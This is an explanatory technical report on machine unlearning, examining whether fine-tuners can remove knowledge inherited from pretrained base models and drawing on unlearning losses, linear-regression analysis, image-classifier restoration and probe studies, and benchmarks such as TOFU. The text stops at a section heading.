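# Machine unlearning and knowledge inherited from pretrained base models

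## How a fine-tuned model inherits knowledge, and what removing it would mean

Machine unlearning techniques change a trained AI model so that it loses chosen data, facts or concepts, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. Interest in them grew out of privacy law, especially the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and later spread to copyright and dangerous knowledge. The classical definition assumes that whoever removes the data also trained the model on it, but few companies are now in that position. Most take a *base model*, which another organisation has pretrained on a large general dataset, and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. The fine-tuned model therefore contains knowledge from the base model that the company did not put there.

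The *base-model developer* pretrains and releases the base model. The *fine-tuner* trains it further, and unlearning counts as further training. The *deployer* puts the resulting model or system to use, and is often the same organisation as the fine-tuner. Experiments can test whether the fine-tuner's unlearning removes knowledge from the developer's pretraining, but who is responsible for the harm if it doesn't is a legal question.

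### How pretraining leaves facts in the weights

A language model is a large set of numbers, its weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining processes a huge corpus in batches, adjusting the weights after each one to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. No step assigns a fact to a particular location in the weights. A model learns to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" correctly because doing so lowers its prediction error, and every further document that states the fact pushes the weights in the same direction. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts occur in a pretraining corpus with how reliably the model recalls them, and found a close, roughly linear relation that appears early in training. Facts about celebrities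 should therefore be among those a base model has learned most strongly.

Text passes through the network in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The evidence that *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews points to the MLPs as the main store of facts, and to a key-value format: a neuron detects a pattern and adds a matching vector to the running representation. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, went looking for neurons tied to single people and places. In the base model Qwen2.5-7B they found one in an early layer that responds to Barack Obama, even under most misspellings of the name. When they multiplied its activation by −3, the model's recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed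 at 0.996. Of 200 such neurons, 131 passed the same sort of test. The neurons also stayed stable through instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant, which is about as direct a picture of inheritance as one could ask for. (The effects were weaker in other model families.)

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, give reason to doubt that cutting out a single neuron would delete a fact. To find which layers must process the name "Angela Merkel" before a model can answer "German", they fed the other layers activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. The model usually needed several non-adjacent layers, and for most facts at least one alternative set of layers also worked, so blocking one route may leave another available. The Obama neuron may well be a point where recall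 can be interrupted rather than the place where the facts are stored, and Yona and colleagues do not claim it is the only mechanism. A link between a concept and its features or facts that stays in the weights after unlearning is a *residual association*, and this redundancy makes residual associations likely.

### What fine-tuning changes, and what the fine-tuner lacks

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining, but it starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones, with far less data and usually smaller steps. The training signal comes only from the new examples. Old abilities can erode as a side effect, but the model isn't specifically trained to lose a fact that the new examples never mention.

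LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular and cheap form of fine-tuning, makes the point literal. The fine-tuner freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds on top:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With an inner dimension (the "rank") of 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 entries, or about 0.4% as many. Removing the add-on restores the base model exactly. Unlearning can also use LoRA, as in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), and the "unlearned" model then consists of all the old weights plus a small correction.

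The fine-tuner usually lacks the pretraining data as well. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, concede in a footnote that researchers who work on large pretrained models do not control the training set or know which examples produced which behaviour. The examples they use for unlearning may never have been in the training set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, add that the original training pipeline and enough computing power may be unavailable.

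### The definition, and two different reference models

The formal definition starts from a training dataset $D$ and a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$. The *forget set* $F$ holds the examples whose content the model should lose, and the *retain set*, $D \setminus F$, those on which it should stay good. The standard of comparison is the *retrained reference model* $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F)$, trained without the forget set. Two training runs with different random seeds give different weights, so the strict version compares probabilities. For every set $R$ of possible models, an unlearning procedure with output $U$ must satisfy

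$$\Pr(U \in R) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F) \in R) + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero, the match is exact.

An unlearned model can still answer correctly on the forget set. It should do so if a model trained without those examples would, either from other documents or by generalising.

The word "retrained" is ambiguous. $D$ consists of the developer's pretraining data $P$ and the fine-tuner's own data $C$. One reference model starts from random weights and is trained on $P$ and $C$ with the unwanted material removed from both. Another starts from the pretrained checkpoint, which was already trained on all of $P$, and repeats only the fine-tuning on what is left of $C$. The second takes far less compute, and it is the right comparison when $P$ never contained the unwanted material. Maini, Feng and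 colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark for this case. They had GPT-4 invent 200 fictional authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, fine-tuned a model on all of them, and judged unlearning of 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors against a model fine-tuned only on the rest.

If the base saw the material, the checkpoint version keeps whatever came from $P$, as Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Suppression or Deletion* when they retrained an image classifier without one of its classes. Yoon and colleagues accept an earlier checkpoint as a stand-in when nothing better exists, but only if it was saved before the forget set was introduced, and they want researchers to state what it fails to approximate. A developer can produce the random-weights version by *pretraining data filtering*, which means removing documents on a subject before pretraining begins.

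### Four methods

Most practical methods adjust the weights to minimise a sum of two terms, $L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$, as *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) sets out. The forget term lowers performance on the forget set, and the retain term preserves performance elsewhere. Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the forget and retain sets.

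Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It minimises $\mathbb{E}_F \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, making the forget-set answers ever less probable. This loss has no lower bound, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that it keeps making full-strength updates on examples the model has already forgotten, until the model produces gibberish. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to counteract this, so the loss becomes $\mathbb{E}_F \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$.

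Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed, replaces the forget term with

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ a positive constant. Differentiate this and the result is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. That factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so the pushing dies away where it has done its work.

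Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the answers alone and scrambles the activations on the way to them. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_F \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants and $h_0$ is the original model's activation. Forget-set text gets pushed towards noise, and other text stays where it was.

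None of the four methods needs the pretraining corpus, which is why fine-tuners can use them. But their formulas don't include the retrained reference model either. The forget term is satisfied once the answer is improbable or the activations are noise, regardless of what else the weights still hold.

### Three aims under one word

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that "unlearning" now covers two problems with different correct answers. *Untraining*, in their terms, removes the influence of particular examples $S$, and its ideal result is $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$. They would reserve the word *unlearning* for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples illustrate. Its ideal result is $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every example of the concept in the training data, including those outside the forget set. They imagine untraining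 one star and two circles from a model trained on a dataset of shapes. The model still gets the circles right, because it can learn about circles from the many that remain, but it no longer gets the star right, because the dataset had few other stars. If the model never memorised the particular examples, untraining them correctly means leaving the model unchanged.

Yoon and colleagues propose almost the opposite terminology. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing a specified dataset's influence, and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. Both papers argue that the goals need separate names and separate measures of success. This report uses "machine unlearning" as the general term, and "untraining" and "concept removal" where the difference matters.

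Deciding what belongs in $S^{\text{full}}$ is hard even for someone who holds all the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Spiderman as an example. Deleting every copyrighted image of him would leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books, red and blue would remove far more than intended. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports a related problem in experiments on image and language models. When many samples similar to the deleted ones stay in the training data, even retraining from scratch doesn't remove all the influence it should.

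Another aim is to prevent an output, whatever the weights contain. A deployer can do this by putting a filter around an unchanged model. Bogen and colleagues insist that this does not replace removal, and that removal does not guarantee it. A model retrained without a certain phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

### A singer in the customer letters

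Suppose a furniture retailer fine-tunes a base model on its customer letters to draft replies. A famous singer has written a dozen letters about a late sofa, in which she gives her home address and complains about a former husband. She asks the retailer to remove her from the model. The retailer does this as thoroughly as it can by deleting her letters, discarding the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning the base checkpoint again on the remaining letters.

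This is perfect untraining with respect to the retailer's own dataset. The information about the sofa is gone, and so is the address if no other document contained it. But the new model still completes sentences about the singer's albums, birthplace and marriages, because the base model already did so before fine-tuning. A comparison with the checkpoint version of the reference model would show no difference, since the new model is that reference. To remove the singer as a concept, the retailer would have to approximate the model that pretraining would have produced without any of the documents about her, but it has neither those documents nor a list of them. It can block her name with a filter, which prevents some outputs but leaves the weights unchanged.

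Maini and colleagues asked what it would even mean to forget a global pop star who appears throughout the pretraining data, but they set the question aside. They thought such removal much less critical because these people are in the public eye anyway, and they expected erasure requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents. That seems a fair guess about who will ask, but it doesn't solve the retailer's problem. The singer may object only to one false or private detail that the web has repeated. A private person whose name appears on a single page poses the same problem if that page is in the developer's corpus and not in the retailer's letters.

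### Three kinds of test

*Suppression* means that the knowledge no longer appears in the model's outputs but remains in its weights. *Deletion* means that the knowledge is gone from the weights too, so the model can regain it only by learning it again. Researchers try to tell the two apart by reading outputs, examining internal representations, and training the model further to see whether the knowledge comes back.

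Reading a model's outputs is the easiest test of unlearning and the closest to what a user sees. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous science, a forerunner of RMU cut the accuracy of the language model Zephyr-7B on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. A correct and specific answer is good evidence that the knowledge remains, but a wrong answer or a refusal fits suppression as well as deletion. Yoon and colleagues also point out that a lower score isn't always better, because a blanket refusal can drive it to zero when a properly retrained model would have got the answer partly right. And the result holds only for the inputs tested. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, altered the forget-set images very slightly and found that unlearned classifiers still recognised altered versions that retrained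 ones did not. On the standard image set CIFAR-10, this affected more than 7% of the forget samples.

Examining internal representations can reveal knowledge that never reaches the output. Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's activations. On the unlearned models in *The WMDP Benchmark*, probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which is encouraging but rules out just one easy way of extracting the answer. Researchers can also copy activations from the original model into another model and see whether the answer reappears. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, did this with a model that had never seen the relevant facts. On its own it predicted 61% of the answer tokens, and with one copied activation vector it predicted all of them. They take this to show that the answer forms at a middle layer and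 that later layers only read it out. But if copied activations can supply an answer to a model that never learned it, restoring an answer this way doesn't by itself prove that the unlearned model had kept it.

Further training is the most direct test of whether the weights still support unlearned knowledge. The return of such knowledge through later training is called *relearning*. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes fine-tuning the unlearned model and a retrained reference model on the same harmless data, then testing both on the forgotten material. The reference model should still lack the knowledge, so if the unlearned model recovers it, the weights were still supporting it. If the new training data contain the facts themselves, any model could learn them, so only a difference in relearning speed is informative. A failure to recover the knowledge shows only that this training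 on this data did not bring it back, and other data might.

For inherited knowledge, the result of the comparison depends on how the reference model was initialized. If it started from the same base checkpoint as the unlearned model, and that checkpoint already contained knowledge of the subject, the comparison may show no difference in how fast the two models recover it.

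## An image classifier retrained without a class

Image classifiers are convenient for studying how much the starting checkpoint matters, because a class is easy to remove completely from the training data. Researchers can drop every picture labelled "bird", train again, and count how many birds the new model still classifies correctly. They can also check whether its activations still distinguish birds from cats and ships. The mechanism behind their results can be seen even in a model with two weights.

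### Why further training leaves old weights in place

A popular shortcut for unlearning is to take the trained model and simply continue training it on the retain set, in the hope that it will lose the rest. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, set out to explain why this works so badly. They studied linear regression, where a model with weights $w$ predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$ and training lowers the squared error. For a single example with target $y$, the gradient is

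$$\nabla_w (w \cdot x - y)^2 = 2\,(w \cdot x - y)\,x$$

Every update is therefore a multiple of the input $x$. If $x$ is zero in some position, the weight in that position doesn't change, however long training runs. If the prediction is already right, no weights change.

Take a retained input (1, 0) and a forget input (0, 1), both with target 1. A model trained on both from zero ends at weights (1, 1). Now train on the retained input alone, from three different starting points:

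| Starting point | Weights before | Weights after | Squared error on the forget input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Zero | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A base model that half-knows the answer | (0, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) | 0.04 |

The base model in the last row is the fine-tuner's situation. It predicts 0.8 for the forget input, and training without that input leaves the 0.8 exactly where it was. Ding and colleagues don't discuss this case. When they write "pretrained model" they mean the original model, trained on the retain and forget sets together, and no upstream developer appears in their analysis. But their algebra extends to it directly. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space that the retained inputs span, and $w_*$ the true weights. Training from a starting point $w_0$ then ends at

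$$w = (I - P)\,w_0 + P\,w_*$$

The first term is the part of the starting weights in directions that training on the retained data doesn't change. The second is what the model learns from that data. Starting from zero removes the first term, but starting from a base model keeps it, even if the fine-tuner retrains flawlessly.

The paper's theorems assume more weights than examples, targets without noise, and training that ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. In the first theorem, the retained and forget inputs have their non-zero entries in different positions. Both the further-trained model and the model retrained from zero then fit the retained data perfectly. On the forget set, the further-trained model still has an error of zero, while the retrained one has an average squared error of

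$$\frac{1}{n_f}\,\lVert X_f^\top w_*^f \rVert^2$$

where $X_f$ holds the $n_f$ forget inputs and $w_*^f$ is the part of the true weights that applies to them. This is the error of a model that predicts zero for every forget example. The second theorem allows the two sets to share some features, and the further-trained model still forgets nothing. The reason is almost trivial: the original model already fits the retained data, so no error is left to drive an update.

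The overlap does change the retrained model. Suppose a model has three weights, and the data consist of a retained input (1, 1, 0) and a forget input (0, 1, 1), both with target 2. Retraining from zero on the retained input gives weights (1, 1, 0), which predict 1 for the forget input. The retrained model gets halfway to the target without ever seeing the forget input, because the two inputs share the middle feature. Birds and cats also share many features, so we should expect a classifier that has never seen a bird to get partway to the right answer on bird images.

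Ding and colleagues propose setting the weights used for the forget data to zero before training continues. They prove that this reproduces the errors of a model retrained from zero if the forget data and the retained data share no weights. If they do share weights, erasing those weights raises the error on the retained data unless the further training covers enough of that data to relearn them. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the shared weights, which leaves a small trace of the forget data in the model. In the three-weight example, the original model is (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), and zeroing only the last weight leaves a prediction of 4/3 for the forget input, compared with 1 after retraining from zero, because the forget example had raised the shared weight. Ding and colleagues treat the difference as negligible, which may be fair for large datasets but isn't obvious in general.

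No weight in a deep network corresponds to just one feature, so the new method uses gradients to estimate which weights to change. An earlier method, SalUn (saliency unlearning), selects the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set and retrains them with random wrong labels for the forget images. The new method protects the weights with the largest gradients on the retain set and changes the others. Both were tested on removing one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. After plain further training, the network still classified 91.6% of the forgotten images correctly, while a retrained model classified none correctly. SalUn reduced this to 0.22% and the new method to 0.02%, in about two and a half minutes compared with 82 for retraining.

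The 91.6% fits the theory well. The improvement is weaker evidence for the masks, because both masked methods also train on mislabelled forget images, which plain further training does not use. The wrong labels could account for much of the improvement. All of these scores also measure only the model's outputs, so they don't show whether its knowledge of the class was deleted or suppressed.

### Restoring the forgotten class

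Jang and colleagues examined the internals of image classifiers in a setting that resembles the last row of the two-weight table. They used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The model had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then applied 12 unlearning methods to remove the bird class from the first copy and the gas pump class from the second.

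One of the 12, labeled "Retrain", starts from the pretrained checkpoint and fine-tunes it on the other nine classes. This is the equivalent of the retrained reference model when training starts from a checkpoint. The fine-tuner's bird pictures cannot have influenced the result, but the base model was pretrained on many pictures of birds, and almost certainly on pictures of gas pumps as well.

To find the forgotten class inside the network, they used *sparse autoencoders*. At each layer, ViT-B/16 represents each patch of the image with 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite these numbers as a list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the others to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original 768 numbers from the few that survive. Because so few features may be active at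 once, each has to capture a pattern that recurs across many images, and some of them line up with things a person could name. Jang and colleagues set $K$ to 16 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for ImageNette. (Sparse autoencoders usually have more features than inputs, and the paper describes them that way, but the code that Jang and colleagues published uses 768 features for 768 inputs.)

The researchers next looked for the features that belong to one class. They discarded features that were always or never active and scored the rest by F1, which combines precision and recall. For the bird class, precision is how often the picture shows a bird when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the picture shows a bird. They kept the best 20 features per class for CIFAR-10 and the best 40 for ImageNette. To test whether recognizing a class depended on its chosen features,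 they switched those features off. Accuracy on that class fell by between 83 and 99 percentage points, while accuracy on the other classes changed by about half a point at most.

The restoration test runs the other way. A picture of a bird goes through both the original model and the unlearned one, and the autoencoder encodes the activations of both at the same layer. For each bird feature $j$, the test replaces the unlearned model's value with

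$$\hat{h}_j = h^{\text{unl}}_j + \alpha\,\bigl(h^{\text{orig}}_j - h^{\text{unl}}_j\bigr)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this would copy the original model's value. The reported experiments use $\alpha = 10$, so a feature with strength 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one ends up at 15.5. The decoder turns the edited features back into activations, which the remaining layers of the unlearned model then process. If the model now classifies the picture as a bird, Jang and colleagues conclude that unlearning had only suppressed the class.

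The figures below are the percentage accuracy on the forgotten class for six of the methods, before restoration and after restoration at layers 8, 9 and 10.

| Method | CIFAR-10, before | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | ImageNette, before | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from checkpoint | 0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 0 | 43.4 | 84.8 | 99.0 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 95.9 |
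| SalUn | 0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 96.3 | 0 | 33.2 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Plain further training | 46.9 | 45.9 | 51.3 | 94.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 84.7 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| EU-K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SCRUB trains a copy of the model to imitate the original on retained images and to diverge from it on forgotten ones. CF-K continues training only the last $k$ layers. EU-K resets those layers to random values and retrains them on the retain set.

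Jang and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods leave information about the class in the intermediate layers and change only what happens at the output, whereas EU-K deletes it. They also conclude that features from pretraining must survive retraining, since even Retrain recovers almost completely. They recommend resetting layers or weakening selected weights to delete a class, and including the intermediate layers in audits of privacy-critical models.

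The second conclusion matters most to anyone who builds on another organisation's model, and the linear example makes it very plausible. Retrain never saw the fine-tuner's birds, so if it still contains something specific to birds, that must have come from pretraining. We still need to check whether the restoration test shows that Retrain contains anything specific to birds.

### What a restored answer measures

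The original model, which was trained on birds, computes the injected bird features from the same picture, so they are available whatever the unlearned model contains. A successful restoration therefore shows that the unlearned model's later layers can turn strong bird features into the output "bird", but not that its earlier layers still produce such features on their own. The copied activations in *TULIP* raised the same problem.

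Those later layers may still have inherited something. If pretraining taught them to process bird features in a certain way, and nine-class fine-tuning did not change this, then the successful restoration reflects it. That would be a kind of residual association, a link that works once something else activates it. It is a weaker finding than the persistence of the class features themselves. It also matters less in practice, because the procedure needs the original model, and anyone who has that model can already use it to recognise birds.

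The Retrain row is also puzzling, because the model classifies the injected features as "bird" more than 95% of the time despite never being trained to do so. A base model with thousands of categories needs a new output layer to sort pictures into ten, and no picture is labelled "bird" during retraining. Training only lowers the bird output on pictures of the other nine classes. The inherited representation may separate birds so well from everything else that the bird output still scores highest for them. But tenfold amplification might also produce activations unlike those of any retained class, in which case the bird output could score highest simply because the other nine score low, with no help from pretraining. Injecting equally strong features unrelated to birds would help to separate the two explanations, but Jang and colleagues don't report such a test. Their released code restores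 only pictures of the forgotten class, so the published scores don't show how often the same injection would cause a cat to be classified as a bird.

Two other rows suggest that the scores don't track remaining knowledge very closely. The model given plain further training recognised 46.9% of the birds without restoration, so it still had the class. After restoration at layer 8 it recognised 45.9%, less than half of Retrain's score, but a good measure of remaining knowledge should rank it above Retrain. CF-K recognised 12.2% of the birds before restoration and 0.1% after, so restoration removed almost all the recognition it still had. The editing step may damage some networks, for instance because the autoencoder doesn't rebuild the activations accurately.

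EU-K's 0% scores are the study's strongest evidence for deletion, but they are hard to interpret. The method leaves the layers below the reset unchanged. If the tested layer is one of these, its activations are identical in the original and unlearned models, so the difference in the formula is zero, the test injects nothing, and the score is 0% even though every bird feature is still present. If the tested layer is inside the reset part, the layers after it started from random values and learned only the nine remaining classes. They were not trained to respond to the old features as the original layers did, so an injection would fail whether or not the earlier layers still separate birds from everything else. The paper doesn't give $k$, but a score of 0% doesn't show deletion in either case, because the paper defines deletion as the absence of class-specific representations from all layers.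 A linear probe on the layers below the reset would be a more direct check.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only vision transformers and only the removal of whole classes. They leave language models, where recovering facts is a separate problem, to later work. They also note that the features depend on the autoencoder's settings and may not capture everything the model does. They cite evidence that sparse autoencoders can extract features even from randomly initialised networks, which is a reason not to read too much into finding a "bird feature". The results also cover only one class per dataset, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs.

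Showing that Retrain inherited its bird features from pretraining requires a comparison with a model that was never pretrained. Someone could train the same ViT-B/16 from random weights on the nine retained classes and repeat the injection. If this also restored bird predictions in 95% of cases, pretraining would not be needed to explain the result, and the test would be measuring how later layers respond to a strong injected signal. If it did not, inheritance would be the better explanation, but the injection might also have failed because the features didn't transfer. Networks that start from different random weights tend to encode the same thing along different directions, so features from one may be meaningless in another. Jang and colleagues match features between models before restoring them, but their matching only corrects for a changed order. A cleaner control would start both the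 original and retrained models from the same base, pretrained on the same photographs minus those labelled as birds.

### Classifiers that start from random weights

No published comparison seems to run exactly this control, but Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) come fairly close with a simpler test in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. They trained ResNets from random weights, then retrained them from random weights without one or more of the classes. For ViT-S/16, a smaller vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, they made the retrained models by fine-tuning the pretrained checkpoint on only the retained classes. They then froze every model's features and trained a linear probe on all the classes, including the removed ones.

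This table gives the probe's accuracy on the removed classes, in per cent, for the original model and then for the retrained one:

| Classes removed | ResNet, random start | ViT-S/16, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0 → 77.4 | 98.2 → 97.7 |
| 3 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0 → 67.3 | 98.2 → 97.4 |
| 10 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.9 → 60.9 | 90.1 → 87.8 |
| 20 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 66.1 → 30.4 | 85.7 → 81.4 |

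All the retrained models scored 0% on the removed classes at the output. The probe lost between 15 and 36 points when retraining started from random weights, but less than five when it started from a pretrained checkpoint. Inheritance would produce this difference, and the result doesn't rely on injecting anything from the original model. It is probably the best evidence so far that retraining a classifier from a checkpoint leaves most of a class's separability in place.

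The comparison is confounded because the networks changed along with the starting weights. The transformers also used enlarged images and had ten epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning, against 150 to 200 for the retrained ResNets. Some of the gap could come from these differences. In the single-class results on CIFAR-100, the ResNet's probe even scored higher after retraining (85.2%) than before (75.0%), the opposite of the expected effect. Those scores are averages over only five classes with large standard deviations, so noise may explain the reversal, but it is still a reason not to rely on any single cell of the table.

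In the ResNet column, a probe picks out a CIFAR-10 class 77.4% of the time using features from a network that never saw that class, in pretraining or afterwards. Guessing would give about 10%. The probe learns the class from labelled examples, but it can only do so because the features already separate it. Gao and colleagues attribute this to features learned on some classes transferring to others. The shared middle weight played the same role in the linear example. A high probe score therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has kept anything it learned from the removed images.

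Some unlearning methods look much better against the retrained model's 77.4% than against zero. On the same CIFAR-10 task, the probe scored 92.6% after SalUn, about 15 points above the model retrained without the class, and 74.8% after SCRUB, slightly below it. Gao and colleagues also let several methods change only the final classifier, which leaves all the features unchanged. Accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to practically zero, so a low output score doesn't show that the features have changed.

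Their own remedy ties each class's output weights to the average features of that class, so the model can't lower its score just by turning those weights away. Combined with UNSIR, a method that first damages the model with adversarial noise and then repairs it on retained data, this lowered the probe score to 31.2%. Gao and colleagues consider it an advantage that such scores fall below the retrained model's. Under the formal definition of unlearning, this is an overshoot, though it may suit someone who wants concept removal and not just untraining.

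*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) reports a larger study, which removed 100 random classes from ResNet-50 models trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K. The best methods came close to a model retrained from scratch when judged by outputs, but the internal representations of all the unlearned models stayed closer to those of the original model than to those of the retrained one. According to the paper, removing random classes is an easy test because similar classes usually remain and keep the relevant features useful. The study therefore adds a harder test that removes classes resembling those in a later task.

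Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, measured how much retrained models differ from one another, which a comparison with a single reference model can't show. They trained ten ResNet-18s without one CIFAR-10 class, varying only the random seed, and compared their representations using centred kernel alignment. This measure is 1 when two networks arrange a set of images in the same way, up to rotation and scale. On the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.84. None of the seven unlearning methods reached that range, and SCRUB, at 0.52, was further from the retrained models than the original model was, at 0.58. SCRUB nearly matched retraining on a linear probe, however, at 46.0% against 45.1%, so a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

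The paper describes the retrained models as trained from scratch, but according to a note to its training settings, the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. The forgotten class was airplanes, which CIFAR-100 does not include, so the pretrained base had never learned that category. The probe's accuracy on airplanes dropped from 98.2% in the original model to 45.1% after retraining, whereas it hardly dropped with the ImageNet base of Gao and colleagues. The comparison is only suggestive, because the networks differ and a briefly trained probe tends to score lower, but it points to the content of the pretraining data, rather than pretraining itself, as the reason accuracy stayed high with the ImageNet base.

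Yong and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on just five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until they recognised 90% of unseen images from that class. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs. Models unlearned with SSD, which shrinks the weights most important to the forget set, needed 25 to 35 epochs and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes. SCRUB needed only four or five, but by then it classified no images from the other classes correctly. Amnesiac, another unlearning method, didn't reach 90% within the time allowed. A probe could still identify its forgotten class 74.7% of the time, so separable features don't guarantee quick relearning.

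SSD's head start must have come from the airplane pictures in the original model's own training. It can't have come from the base model, because the retrained models began from the same kind of CIFAR-100 checkpoint and had no head start.

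## Facts learned in pretraining compared with facts added by fine-tuning

Researchers can retrain a small image classifier without one of its classes in little more than an hour. Nobody repeats the pretraining of a large language model to see what it would know without a particular fact, and that fact may appear in thousands of documents. Most experiments on unlearning in language models therefore started with facts that the experimenters had added themselves.

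### Why the first benchmarks used invented people

Maini and colleagues invented the 200 authors in TOFU so that a model could learn about them only from fine-tuning. The researchers therefore knew exactly what to remove and could produce the retrained reference model with little compute. They had in mind the real case of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article.

When Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a general prompt, most of the fictitious authors it produced had birth years between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often contained "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model pretrained on similar text could guess such details without having learned them in fine-tuning. For the final version of the data, they therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a catalogue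 of real books.

Having a reference model also allows a stricter test than counting wrong answers. For each question $q$, Maini and colleagues compute a "truth ratio":

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a\,|\,q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\,|\,q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, $A$ contains five false answers in the same style, and the exponents correct for length. If the false answers score 0.1 on average and the true one 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, so the model still scores the true answer higher. A statistical test compares the unlearned model's ratios on the forget set with those of the reference model. None of the baseline methods in the original study unlearned effectively.

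TOFU tests whether a model can forget facts added by fine-tuning, but not whether it can forget facts learned in pretraining. *The WMDP Benchmark* did target knowledge from pretraining, but didn't compare it with knowledge added by fine-tuning. Most benchmarks, like TOFU, test fine-tuned knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and six of them test only knowledge that researchers had added by fine-tuning. TOFU is still in use, and the experiments in *ICCU* (2026) begin by fine-tuning a base model on all 4,000 of TOFU's question-answer pairs.

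Fine-tuning a model on the facts to be unlearned guarantees that it has seen them, but *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that this also changes the model's original distribution of knowledge. The model may also fail to learn the facts. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on existing image-and-text benchmarks had not properly memorised the invented identities. If a model scores low before unlearning, a low score afterwards is little evidence that it forgot anything.

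### The same facts with and without fine-tuning

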